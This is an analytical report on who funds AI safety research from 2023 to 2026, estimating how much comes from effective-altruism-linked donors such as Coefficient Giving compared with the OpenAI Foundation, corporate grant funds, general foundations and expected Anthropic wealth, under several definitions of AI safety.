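The largest joint fund is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. When it announced its first 60 grants, UK AISI said that new contributions had raised the total to £27 million. The backers fall into several groups:

- **Public bodies** include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes and two British research funders.
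- **Companies** include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.
- **Private funders** include Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund.

Counting the whole £27 million as philanthropy would therefore be a mistake. The clearest single contribution is from OpenAI, whose *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* puts it at $7.5 million (roughly £5.5 million, or a fifth of the total). The Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from many donors, so its contribution could be partly EA-linked.

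Some companies give services instead of cash. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Researchers can't pay salaries with these credits, and providing them may cost the company less than their face value, so counting them as cash at full value would overstate the company's contribution.

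One could reasonably count the companies' cash gifts as philanthropy, because the money pays outside researchers to do the same work that foundations support. But the companies also benefit from research that makes their products safer, and they have an interest in which problems the researchers choose. A grantee who wants independence from the AI industry would therefore not see OpenAI as a substitute for Good Ventures.

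### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could eventually give far more than any of these funds. In October 2025 OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company controlled by this nonprofit foundation. By the end of the year the foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other US charity, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The stake included $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares. The foundation had about $14 million on hand at the start of the year, so its ability to give depends almost entirely on the value of one company.

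In 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations. Most of this probably went to community groups, because the foundation launched a $50 million fund for them that year and had not yet started its AI safety grants.

In March 2026 Bret Taylor, chair of the OpenAI Foundation's board, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it would invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, communities and "AI resilience". The foundation uses that term for helping society cope with the risks of AI. The investment included the first part of an earlier $25 billion promise for curing diseases and AI resilience, which had no published deadline or split between the two causes.

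Around the start of June, Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI who leads the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. He wrote that OpenAI's early team had thought the benefits of AI depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, but that the foundation now saw this as one part of a larger task. Only one of the programme's four areas clearly counts as AI safety under both definitions.

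| Area | Existential-risk definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| AI model safety | yes | yes |
| Preventing engineered pandemics | usually a separate cause | partly |
| Protecting critical computer systems | partly | partly |
| AI's effects on young people | no | yes |

The foundation did not divide the $130 million among the four areas. An even split would give model safety $32.5 million, more than three times Schmidt Sciences' first round. The true amount could be much lower, because in August the foundation was still looking for its first dedicated grantmaker in model safety. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes a programme that would fund independent tests, industry standards and research on how to interpret, align and control AI systems. All of this could count under the existential-risk definition. On 1 October the foundation's home page still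 linked to Zaremba's essay as the latest news on AI resilience.

By then the foundation had announced several large grant programmes in other areas:

| Programme | Amount | When announced |
|---|---|---|
| First grants in life sciences | $100 million | April 2026 |
| AI resilience | more than $130 million | about June 2026 |
| Public health data | more than $125 million | September 2026 |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | October 2026 |

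*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) gives the health data figure, and *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) reports the $50 million for 163 community groups. The four programmes total about $405 million, more than half of it for medicine and biology.

In December 2026, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the same tax filing, said that the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. These amounts cover all its programmes. If model safety received $32.5 million, that was about 3% of the approved total. But the four announced programmes account for less than half of the $1 billion, and some of the rest may also have gone to AI resilience.

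The foundation's staff and board include people with ties to EA's main funder. Jacob Trefethen, who leads its medical programme, previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving. Paul Christiano, who joined the board in September 2026, was a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it made its 2017 grant to OpenAI. These ties do not make the foundation's money EA-linked under the narrow or middle test, because the money comes from its stake in OpenAI and its own staff and board choose the grants. They are more relevant to whether people with similar views make most of the field's decisions.

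### The general foundations

The large general foundations have promised more money than Schmidt Sciences or the company funds, but mainly for problems other than AI safety. In November 2023, ten of them jointly pledged more than $200 million, with the support of Vice President Kamala Harris. MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest* lists the ten as Packard, Democracy Fund, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Open Society and Wallace Global Fund.

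It is unclear how much of this money was new. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) described the $200 million as already committed, and the foundations' joint statement said they were "contributing" it. Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* said the ten foundations already "have $200 million invested in this field". But Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Joins Philanthropic Coalition* (2023) described the sum as a future investment, with grants "in the coming years". None of the four documents gave an end date. A tally that counts all $200 million as new money for 2023 could include grants from earlier years.

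The pledge had five aims: protecting democracy and rights, using AI in the public interest, supporting workers, making AI companies more transparent and accountable, and developing international rules. The aim on transparency and accountability also mentions interpretability, which in AI safety usually means working out what happens inside a model. But the foundations' examples for this aim are about racial, social and economic bias and about monopoly power in the technology industry. Their examples for international rules include research on discrimination. The joint statement mentions threats to national and international security, but none of the five aims is about AI escaping human control.

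Almost all of the pledge therefore falls outside the existential-risk definition. Some of it may fall outside the broad definition too, because using AI to deliver "breakthroughs to improve quality of life" is not safety work. If the foundations divided the $200 million evenly among the five aims, excluding that aim would leave $160 million.

A larger coalition, Humanity AI, followed on 14 October 2025, when ten foundations committed $500 million over five years. Its members are Doris Duke, Ford, Lumina, Kapor, MacArthur, Mellon, Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Packard and Siegel Family Endowment. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* and Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) both give the amount, the period and the members.

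The members agreed to make grants in at least one of five areas: democracy, education, culture, work and security. The announcement's examples for security, the area that seems closest to preventing catastrophe, are driverless cars and automated decisions about credit. Even if security received a fifth of the money and all of that went to existential risk, the total would be $20 million a year, and the true amount is probably much smaller.

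Humanity AI's money also takes two forms. Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages a pooled fund, which was due to start making grants in 2026. The members make "aligned" grants through their own programmes, and planned to start doing so in autumn 2025. Foundations might have made some of these aligned grants anyway, so the $500 million may not all be extra funding.

Six foundations belong to both coalitions: Ford, Kapor, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Packard. The 2023 pledge has no end date, so a grant one of them makes in 2026 could count towards both pledges. Adding the pledges to get $700 million risks counting such grants twice.

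### What the funders announced, committed and paid

The table compares the main programmes. A blank in the last two columns means the funder has announced funding without giving a total for that stage.

| Programme | Announced | Committed to recipients | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, AI safety | $10 million | more than $10 million | |
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million | | |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | | |
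| Alignment Project | £27 million | | |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | part of $25 billion | more than $130 million, being finalised in June 2026 | |
| OpenAI Foundation, all programmes | at least $1 billion in a year | $1 billion | several hundred million dollars |
| 2023 foundation pledge | more than $200 million | | |
| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | | |

Only the OpenAI Foundation has a figure for money paid, and that figure covers medicine and community groups as well as AI. AI safety researchers could therefore have received much less money from outside effective altruism than the announced totals.

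### How outside money looks to a grantee

A grantee with several funders may still depend mainly on one of them. FAR.AI planned to use its $30 million in commitments from 2025 to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes the money as diversified funding that will help the group stay independent. It lists the AI Safety Fund, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET as funders, but doesn't give the amount from each.

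These five funders drew on fewer than five separate sources of money. CSET relied mainly on Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn both contributed to the AI Safety Fund, so each may have supported FAR.AI both directly and through the fund.

Coefficient Giving probably supplied most of the $30 million, although the size of its grant is not in FAR.AI's announcement. The other funders usually make much smaller grants. Schmidt's first 27 projects received about $370,000 each on average, and McAleese puts SFF's average AI safety grant at $274,000. The AI Safety Fund had only $10 million for all its grantees. The table assumes that FAR.AI received exactly $30 million, all of it from the five named funders.

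| Average gift from each of the other four | Their combined gifts | Coefficient Giving's gift | Coefficient Giving's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1.2 million | $28.8 million | 96% |
| $1 million | $4 million | $26 million | 87% |
| $3.75 million | $15 million | $15 million | 50% |

Coefficient Giving could have supplied less than half only if the other four gave more than $3.75 million each on average, about ten times Schmidt's average grant and 14 times SFF's. This is not proof, because one of the four may have made an unusually large grant, but only a very large one would change the result.

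Coefficient Giving's share of FAR.AI's yearly budget could be lower than its share of the commitments. Suppose it gave $26 million over three years and the other funders gave $4 million for one year. It would supply 87% of the commitments but 68% of the first year's money. Its share would rise in the second year unless the other funders renewed their grants.

FAR.AI's new supporters still matter. Its grant from Schmidt Sciences could lead to more funding later, and might help it persuade other donors who are wary of EA. But the number of named funders is weak evidence of whether FAR.AI could survive losing its largest one.

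### Real growth, or money for other problems

These announcements may show that AI safety no longer depends on EA donors, since Schmidt Sciences has an established programme, AI companies support outside researchers, and the country's richest charity has started hiring grantmakers in the field. One could also conclude that the outside money is small and mostly goes to other problems. Which interpretation is right depends mainly on how AI safety is defined.

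The next table gives rough totals for the money announced or committed from 2023 to 2026. The totals assume that the OpenAI Foundation divides its $130 million evenly among its four areas, and that only model safety meets the existential-risk definition. The general foundations' pledges count in full under the broad definition and not at all under the existential-risk one. Including companies' gifts and Tallinn's contribution to the AI Safety Fund slightly inflates the outside total.

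| Source | Existential-risk definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt Sciences, first round | $10 million | $10 million |
| AI Safety Fund | $10 million | $10 million |
| Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million | $10 million |
| OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | $7.5 million |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | $32.5 million | $130 million |
| 2023 foundation pledge | none | $200 million |
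| Humanity AI | none | $500 million |
| Total | $70 million | about $868 million |

Under the existential-risk definition, the outside money is small. Coefficient Giving committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025, more than seven times the $70 million of outside money in the table. Its $36 million grant to Redwood Research, which Stan reported, is larger than Schmidt's first round, the AI Safety Fund and the Fast Grants combined. The table leaves out smaller foundations, individual donors and the private money in the rest of the Alignment Project, but those sources would have to add about $450 million to match Coefficient Giving's two-year total.

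The evidence for growth under this definition is also weak. Of the $70 million, funders announced $20 million in 2023, $10 million in 2025 and $40 million in 2026. But $32.5 million of the 2026 amount is the estimate for the OpenAI Foundation's model safety grants. Without it, the outside money in the table fell after 2023. Coefficient Giving's commitments, meanwhile, rose by $183 million between 2024 and 2025.

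Under the broad definition, outside money is a large part of the field. The $868 million is well above Coefficient Giving's $519 million, but the comparison depends on counting pledges that run until 2030. Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of the $351 million Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. The general foundations also fund work on AI's social effects outside these two coalitions, so the pledges may understate their spending.

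The OpenAI Foundation could change the result under either definition. If it spent its $25 billion over ten years, with 5% going to model safety, it would give that work $125 million a year, more than the $70 million that all the outside sources in the table provided over four years.

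## 2025 and 2026: the latest tallies and the shares they imply

By late 2026 the OpenAI Foundation had not yet published any AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving was then the field's largest funder.

### Coefficient Giving's own totals

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving reported that it had committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expected the 2026 total to pass $1 billion, and it committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity, which received $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first eight months of 2026.

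A few large grants account for much of the growth. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its grantmakers also recommended more than $70 million for Redwood Research over two years and $68 million for Epoch AI over three. The three grants total about $298 million, or 30% of $1 billion. The Redwood and Epoch grants add $138 million to commitments but fund only about $58 million of work a year, so spending will rise more slowly than commitments.

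Coefficient Giving said it made the increase because it thinks AI that transforms society may arrive within a few years and because it expects a wave of new donors. It argued that money is worth more to organisations now than in two years, since they need time to hire and plan. This strategy raises its share of the field's funding now, but may lower it later if the new donors appear.

It also made decisions faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for an institute planned by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Fewer people therefore decide on each grant as the grants get larger, which matters if the worry is that judgement is concentrated as well as money.

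The public grant lists show little of this growth. In mid-October 2026, the lists for Coefficient Giving's AI fund and its general catastrophic risks fund showed $286.9 million for the year, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. That was less than the organisation had committed in August alone. The lists did not include the Resolution grant, the new Redwood grant or the Tsimerman grant. The same two lists showed $409.3 million for 2025, so relying on them would suggest that Coefficient Giving was giving less in 2026.

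Coefficient Giving's investments cause a different problem, because a tally could count the same dollar as AI safety, global health, or both. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures sometimes invest in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that the two funders would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, because it wanted its policy funding to be free of any financial interest in the companies affected. The malaria charity reports that Coefficient Giving expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

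### The funder bulletin, row by row

The bulletin compares Coefficient Giving with the field's other funders. Manifund compiles it for people who are looking for money or want to donate, and warns that many of its figures are best guesses from public information. The version of 1 November 2026 lists 13 funders, some of them little known outside the field:

- **Macroscopic** is a Swiss nonprofit that works on AI misuse, AI welfare and cooperation between AI systems, and also funds animal welfare.
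- **Astralis** pools money from more than a dozen donors, mainly for AI safety in Europe and Asia.
- **AISTOF**, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, makes fast grants to fill urgent gaps.
- **BlueDot Impact** trains people to work on AI safety and began making grants at scale in 2026.
- **GTR** is the Berlin-based foundation of the German investor Jan Beckers and his sister Lisa.

The amounts are in millions of dollars.

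| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | its own forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview | 60 | 200 | a target in hiring materials, since taken down |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | an upper limit for all its causes |
| Astralis | no figure | 100 | its target for the year |
| SFF | 35 | 64 | published recommendations |
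| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | expected size of its first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | private communication |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | grants so far, projected to December |
| GTR | no figure | 10 | a pledge of €50 million over three to seven years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | grants so far, projected to December |
| LTFF and its successor | 1.2 | 4 | mainly the LTFF's closing balance |
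| Total | 566 | 1,852 | |

Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the listed money in 2025. Its share is expected to fall to 54% in 2026 because, although its own giving would more than double, the other funders' combined total would grow much faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

Some of that rise comes from gaps in the 2025 column. The column has no figure for Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If Astralis spent about $20 million of that in 2025, Coefficient Giving's share that year was 70%.

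The $409 million is also uncertain. It combines $324 million from the AI fund with $85 million from the general catastrophic risks fund, and some of the $85 million may have gone to work on other dangers. Coefficient Giving's 2025 share falls to 69% if we use its own total of $351 million, and to 67% if we count only the AI fund. The share is roughly 70% with any of these totals.

AISTOF's $15 million for 2025 is an estimate from Trace, Manifund's grant database. Someone privately gave Manifund the 2026 figure of $40 million, but Trace's estimate is $25 million. AISTOF says only that it has raised more than $30 million since 2023, so either its fundraising has grown a lot or the 2026 figure is too high.

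The LTFF gave about $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024, but only $1.2 million in 2025. The $4 million in the 2026 column is close to the $3.7 million the fund had left when it closed that August. Much of that balance went into the first round of Lightcone Commons, where the bulletin counts it a second time.

Other money is also counted twice. BlueDot's grants come partly from a $25.6 million Coefficient Giving grant, and AISTOF made $2.8 million of its 2026 grants through Manifund. Even if all of BlueDot's $11 million came from Coefficient Giving, removing this double counting and the LTFF's would raise Coefficient Giving's 2026 share by only half a percentage point.

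### The EA-linked share in each year

Most of the established funders pass the same tests as in earlier years, but the 2026 SFF round is split. Tallinn's $34.1 million passes only the wide test, while Moskovitz's $29 million passes even the narrow one. Lightcone Commons and BlueDot each have several backers, including Tallinn or Coefficient Giving, so they count only under the wide test.

Macroscopic, Astralis, AISTOF, Manifund and GTR are hard to classify. They support many of the same kinds of work as EA grantmakers, but the bulletin has little information on where most of their money comes from. The wide share is therefore a range, with all five left out of the EA-linked money at the low end and included at the high end. Schmidt Sciences and the OpenAI Foundation count as outside EA under every test.

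| Share of the listed money | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving alone | 72% | 54% |
| EA-linked, narrow test | 72% | 56% |
| EA-linked, middle test | 83% | 67% |
| EA-linked, wide test | 89% to 98% | 71% to 85% |
| Clearly outside EA | 2% | 15% |

In 2025 the only money clearly from outside EA was Schmidt Sciences' $10 million. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the $270 million in clearly non-EA money, so nearly all of the apparent diversification depends on one new funder.

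The narrow share assumes that all of Coefficient Giving's money comes from Good Ventures. This is reasonable for 2025, because the public grant lists have mostly left out other donors' money. It is weaker for 2026, because the $1 billion is the organisation's own total and may include outside donors. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS that more of these donors were joining all the time. If outside donors supplied a fifth of the $1 billion, as they did of the organisation's giving to all causes in 2025, the narrow share for 2026 would be 45% of the listed money, although EA-rooted grantmakers would still direct two-thirds of it.

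Tallinn's share of the field's funding has fallen. SFF's annual total changed little between 2023 and 2025 ($33 million, $41 million, then $35 million), and it rose in 2026 largely because Moskovitz joined. In 2024 Coefficient Giving committed about four times as much to AI safety as SFF gave to all causes, and in 2025 ten times as much. Whether Tallinn counts as an EA donor could determine whether EA donors provided most of the field's funding in 2019, but it changes the EA share for 2025 by only about six percentage points.

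### How firm the 2026 figures are

The 2026 column mixes forecasts with targets, upper limits and guesses. SFF's figure is among the firmest because SFF has published its recommendations. But SFF lowered the total by about $1.4 million within two weeks and publicly withdrew one recommendation after objecting to the recipient's public statements.

Longview's row is much less certain. Earlier in 2026, Manifund forecast $350 million for Longview by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website. It has since lowered the forecast to $200 million. The $150 million difference is larger than the combined 2026 figures for SFF, Lightcone Commons and AISTOF.

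The OpenAI Foundation's row has the largest effect on the share from outside EA. Manifund bases its $250 million forecast on the foundation's statement in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in AI resilience grants, with more to come. By 1 November the foundation had not published a list of these grants. Much of the money may fall outside the existential-risk definition, because model safety is only one of the programme's four areas. The table changes one forecast at a time, holding the others fixed.

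| Change to the 2026 forecast | Coefficient Giving's share | Clearly outside EA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 15% |
| OpenAI Foundation gives only $130 million | 58% | 9% |
| A quarter of the foundation's $250 million goes to model safety, and only that counts | 60% | 5% |
| Longview gives $60 million, as in 2025 | 58% | 16% |
| Coefficient Giving commits only $700 million | 45% | 17% |

Coefficient Giving remains the largest funder in every row, but the outside share ranges from 5% to 17%. It is too early to say firmly that the field diversified in 2026, because the OpenAI Foundation's grant list is not yet available.

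The bulletin also leaves some funders out of its table. FLI made eight grants in 2025 worth $7.1 million, too little to change the shares much. The chipmaker NVIDIA promised computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for AI safety and security research in Britain. Counting $50 million of that in 2026 would raise the outside share from 15% to 17%, if a company's gift of its own products counts as philanthropy at full price. The Navigation Fund announced that it would give AI safety $20 million a year, but Manifund thinks this never happened, and the promise no longer appears on the fund's website.

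### The critics' tallies

Some critics of the field have added up its funding too, mainly to show how much money funds warnings about AI. The best-known tallies are by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture who maps the organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

| Weiss-Blatt's tally | Total | Coefficient Giving's part |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about $500 million | no percentage |
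| A second summary | $883 million | no percentage |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | "by far" the largest |
| October 2026 | $2.879 billion | 71% |

The first two tallies used publicly available data and left out the $665 million cryptocurrency gift to FLI. In a post saved in the bookmark collection *Test Information Space*, Weiss-Blatt adds the gift to both, raising them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion, and summarises the result as "over $1 billion" from effective altruism for AI existential risk.

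That one gift therefore more than doubles the first tally. It would also make Coefficient Giving look less dominant. If Coefficient Giving had supplied 71% of the $883 million, adding the gift would cut its share to about 40%.

Counting all $665 million as AI safety funding is hard to defend, since FLI also works on other dangers and passed much of the money on. The earlier tallies also can't show what share of AI safety philanthropy comes from EA, because they were designed to count EA's money and have no total for everyone else's.

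The October 2026 tally mixes past grants, transfers between organisations and projections. Its percentage implies that about $2.04 billion comes from Coefficient Giving, which committed $519 million to AI safety in 2024 and 2025 combined and far less in most earlier years. The $2.04 billion therefore almost certainly includes much of the $1 billion expected for 2026, and has not all reached recipients.

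#### How David Sacks used the figure

In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, cited Weiss-Blatt's research in a post on X. Roytburg (2025) reported in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by EA billionaires. As evidence, Sacks pointed to polls in which 83% of people in China and 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

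An Open Philanthropy spokesperson replied that much of the organisation's work focused on science and technology because technology had greatly improved human well-being. The spokesperson told Roytburg that AI could speed up science and economic growth but also posed unprecedented risks, "a view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". The spokesperson did not dispute the $1 billion figure.

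Other parts of Sacks's argument are weaker than the amount. Weiss-Blatt's total is for efforts to study or reduce existential risk, which include years of technical research as well as advocacy. Treating all of it as spending on a publicity campaign would wrongly include grants for studying neural networks. The polls also don't show that donors caused the gap in opinion between China and the United States, since the countries differ in many other ways that could affect it. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, which are not the dangers these donors emphasise.

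Adelstein also thought the field was more fragmented than Weiss-Blatt and Sacks suggested, because the map contains hundreds of separate groups. But hundreds of groups can still depend on one funder. Weiss-Blatt is right that most of the money comes from a small circle of donors, and the funders' own figures support this. We can't tell from funding totals whether those donors coordinate what the groups say.

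### Why critics and supporters get similar shares

Weiss-Blatt attributes 71% of the money to Coefficient Giving, and the 2025 column of Manifund's bulletin gives 72%, although Weiss-Blatt's total is five times as large.

The totals differ mainly because they cover different periods. The bulletin's $566 million is for one year, while Weiss-Blatt's $2.879 billion covers many years and includes projections. If a funder supplies about 70% of the money in most years, it also supplies about 70% of the total over many years.

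Both sides also rely on public records from the same few funders, so they are likely to miss the same private donations. Both concentrate on existential risk, which excludes most of the general foundations' money. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent counts would be.

The match is also partly coincidence. Adding the bulletin's two columns puts Coefficient Giving's share at 58%, because the newer funders expect to give so much in 2026. Weiss-Blatt's tally also includes projections, so the 58% may be the fairer figure to compare it with.

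Errors in the October tally could also offset each other. The tally leaves about $835 million for funders other than Coefficient Giving. If $100 million of that originally came from Coefficient Giving, counting it only once would raise Coefficient Giving's share from 71% to 74%. If $500 million of Coefficient Giving's part was a projection, removing it would lower the share from 71% to 65%.

*Announcing Trace* reports that the database held $2.8 billion of AI safety funding from more than 700 funders when it launched in August 2026. By 1 November, the cumulative total had risen to $3.5 billion, but the number of grants had risen by only about 400. The additions therefore averaged roughly $1.75 million each, and some were probably large grants or estimates. Trace lists individual grants for only 9% of AISTOF's estimated $47 million.

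### Expected gifts from Anthropic and OpenAI wealth

Wealth from the AI companies could eventually far exceed all these sums. Nan Ransohoff of Stripe estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of that each year, they would give $37 billion a year. In an interview with Smith, Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving rounded this to about $40 billion and compared it to four or five Gates Foundations.

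The $40 billion projection covers all American philanthropy, not just AI safety. Stan stresses that the figure comes from a model and depended on the companies going public. Berger said Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" how large its own share would be, because the potential donors were individuals who would decide for themselves.

Even 1% of the $40 billion would give AI safety $400 million a year, more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. At 5%, it would get $2 billion a year, more than all 13 funders in the bulletin combined expect to give in 2026. Ransohoff's estimate gives no basis for choosing either percentage.

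Anthropic's founders and staff have made three kinds of promises to donate. They can now start planning the gifts, because the company went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

| Source | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price | voluntary and revocable |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the same valuation | the company will own the fund |
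| Employees | no published total | many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 |

Anthropic describes the co-founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable in its filing, according to Sataua (2026), *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, so it is not a legal commitment. Its dollar value also changes with the share price, as *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) notes. The pledge's value rose from nearly $80 billion in late October to $112 billion four weeks later, with no increase in the percentage pledged.

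The Public Benefit Fund may do little for AI safety research. Anthropic plans to continue its own safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). The only possible use Anthropic has named is helping with AI's effects on the labour market, which could count as AI safety under the broad definition but not under the existential-risk one.

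Employees' priorities are also unknown. The Associated Press reported, in the story that KQED carried, that nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are competing for the same donors. The philosopher Peter Singer called the new wealth a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. A donor who shares EA's outlook may well prefer those causes. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) forecast tens of billions of dollars for the movement, but described its causes as ranging from AI safety to shrimp welfare.

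An EA funder can give much of its money to causes other than AI safety. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures promised another $3.5 billion to programmes that GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for malaria. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, puts the total for 2026 to 2028 at $4.5 billion. That averages $1.5 billion a year, compared with the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

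Even gifts that reach AI safety will be hard to classify. Olson writes that Anthropic's founders and some of its employees have close ties to EA. A co-founder's gift could pass the middle test, only the wide test, or no test, depending on who advises the donor and which groups the money supports.

Anthropic matched some early employees' donations at three to one, which also complicates the count. If an employee gives $1 million to an EA fund and the company adds $3 million, the EA-linked total is $4 million if the match is classified by the employee's choice of fund, but only $1 million if it is classified separately as corporate money.

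Whether Anthropic donors follow EA-rooted advisers could matter more than any correction to the existing tallies. If these donors gave AI safety $1 billion a year on top of the $1.85 billion in the 2026 column, the EA-linked share under the middle test would range from 43% if none followed such advisers to 78% if all did.

A fall in AI share prices could remove much of this money before anyone gives it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, a set of notes for a strategy summit, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter reported a 10% estimate from Anthropic's AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Such a fall would reduce the co-founders' pledge from $112 billion to about $22 billion. Chen, who founded Manifund, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI. If so, a crash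 would shrink both old and new EA money, and the field might lose much of its funding with little change in EA's share.

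## How the share changes with the definitions

The EA-linked share for 2023 ranges from 21% to 99%, depending on the definitions. That year is the best for comparing definitions because *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates contributions from companies, universities and small donors as well as from the main funds. The table lists McAleese's estimates in millions of dollars and marks which count as EA-linked.

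| Component | Amount | Narrow test | Wide test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 46.0 | yes | yes |
| SFF, mainly Jaan Tallinn's money | 30.0 | no | yes |
| LTFF | 4.3 | yes | yes |
| Members of Giving What We Can | 1.0 | yes | yes |
| Other individual donors | 1.0 | no | no |
| Grant funds sponsored by AI companies | 20.0 | no | no |
| Academic research | 11.0 | no | no |
| Companies' own safety teams | 32.0 | no | no |
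| Total | 145.3 | 51.3 | 81.3 |

Giving What We Can's members count as EA-linked because they pledged through an EA organisation. Counting their $1 million as non-EA money would lower the share by about one percentage point. The middle test gives the same result as the narrow one here because McAleese has no separate figure for money that Longview or Open Philanthropy directed from other donors.

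### What companies spent on their safety teams

McAleese calculated the figure for companies by guessing the headcount of their safety teams, multiplying it by a typical salary, and doubling the result. This estimates what the teams would cost as nonprofits like Redwood Research or MIRI. Payroll taxes and benefits add about 30% to a salary, and the rest of the doubling covers offices, travel and computing. McAleese chose the factor of two after looking at one tax return from each of those nonprofits. MIRI's total spending was 1.6 times its wage bill, and Redwood's was 3.3 times.

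The last column below uses the middle of each range for staff numbers. Conjecture is a small AI company founded in 2022.

| Company | Safety staff | Yearly cost per person | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 5 to 20 | $400,000 | $5.0 million |
| OpenAI | 5 to 20 | $600,000 | $7.5 million |
| Anthropic | 10 to 40 | $600,000 | $15.0 million |
| Conjecture | 5 to 15 | $300,000 | $3.0 million |
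| Total | 25 to 95 | | $30.5 million |

McAleese's own total is $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. The model behind it seems to vary both the cost per person and the number of people. Adding up the separate ranges for the four companies gives a much wider range, from about $12 million to $73 million. McAleese's range is narrower because the four guesses are unlikely to all be too high, or all too low, at once.

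The staff numbers are the weakest part of the estimate. Half of the money in the table depends on a guess that 10 to 40 of Anthropic's 164 employees at the time worked on safety. The total also depends heavily on doubling salaries to estimate the cost per person. Using MIRI's ratio for all four companies instead would lower the $32 million to about $26 million, and using Redwood's would raise it to about $53 million. McAleese also assumes a salary of $360,000 at Anthropic, which should double to $720,000 per person, and correcting this small inconsistency would add $3 million.

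McAleese expects the estimate to be too low, because companies like OpenAI probably spend much more on computing than nonprofits do. Nobody outside the companies can easily check this. It's also hard to separate safety computing from commercial computing when a company trains and tests the same model for both purposes.

### What universities and company grant funds added

The $11 million for academic research combines $1 million, McAleese's best guess for an ordinary year, with $10 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for the programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. The $1 million covers AI safety research that EA funds did not pay for, such as a government-funded PhD.

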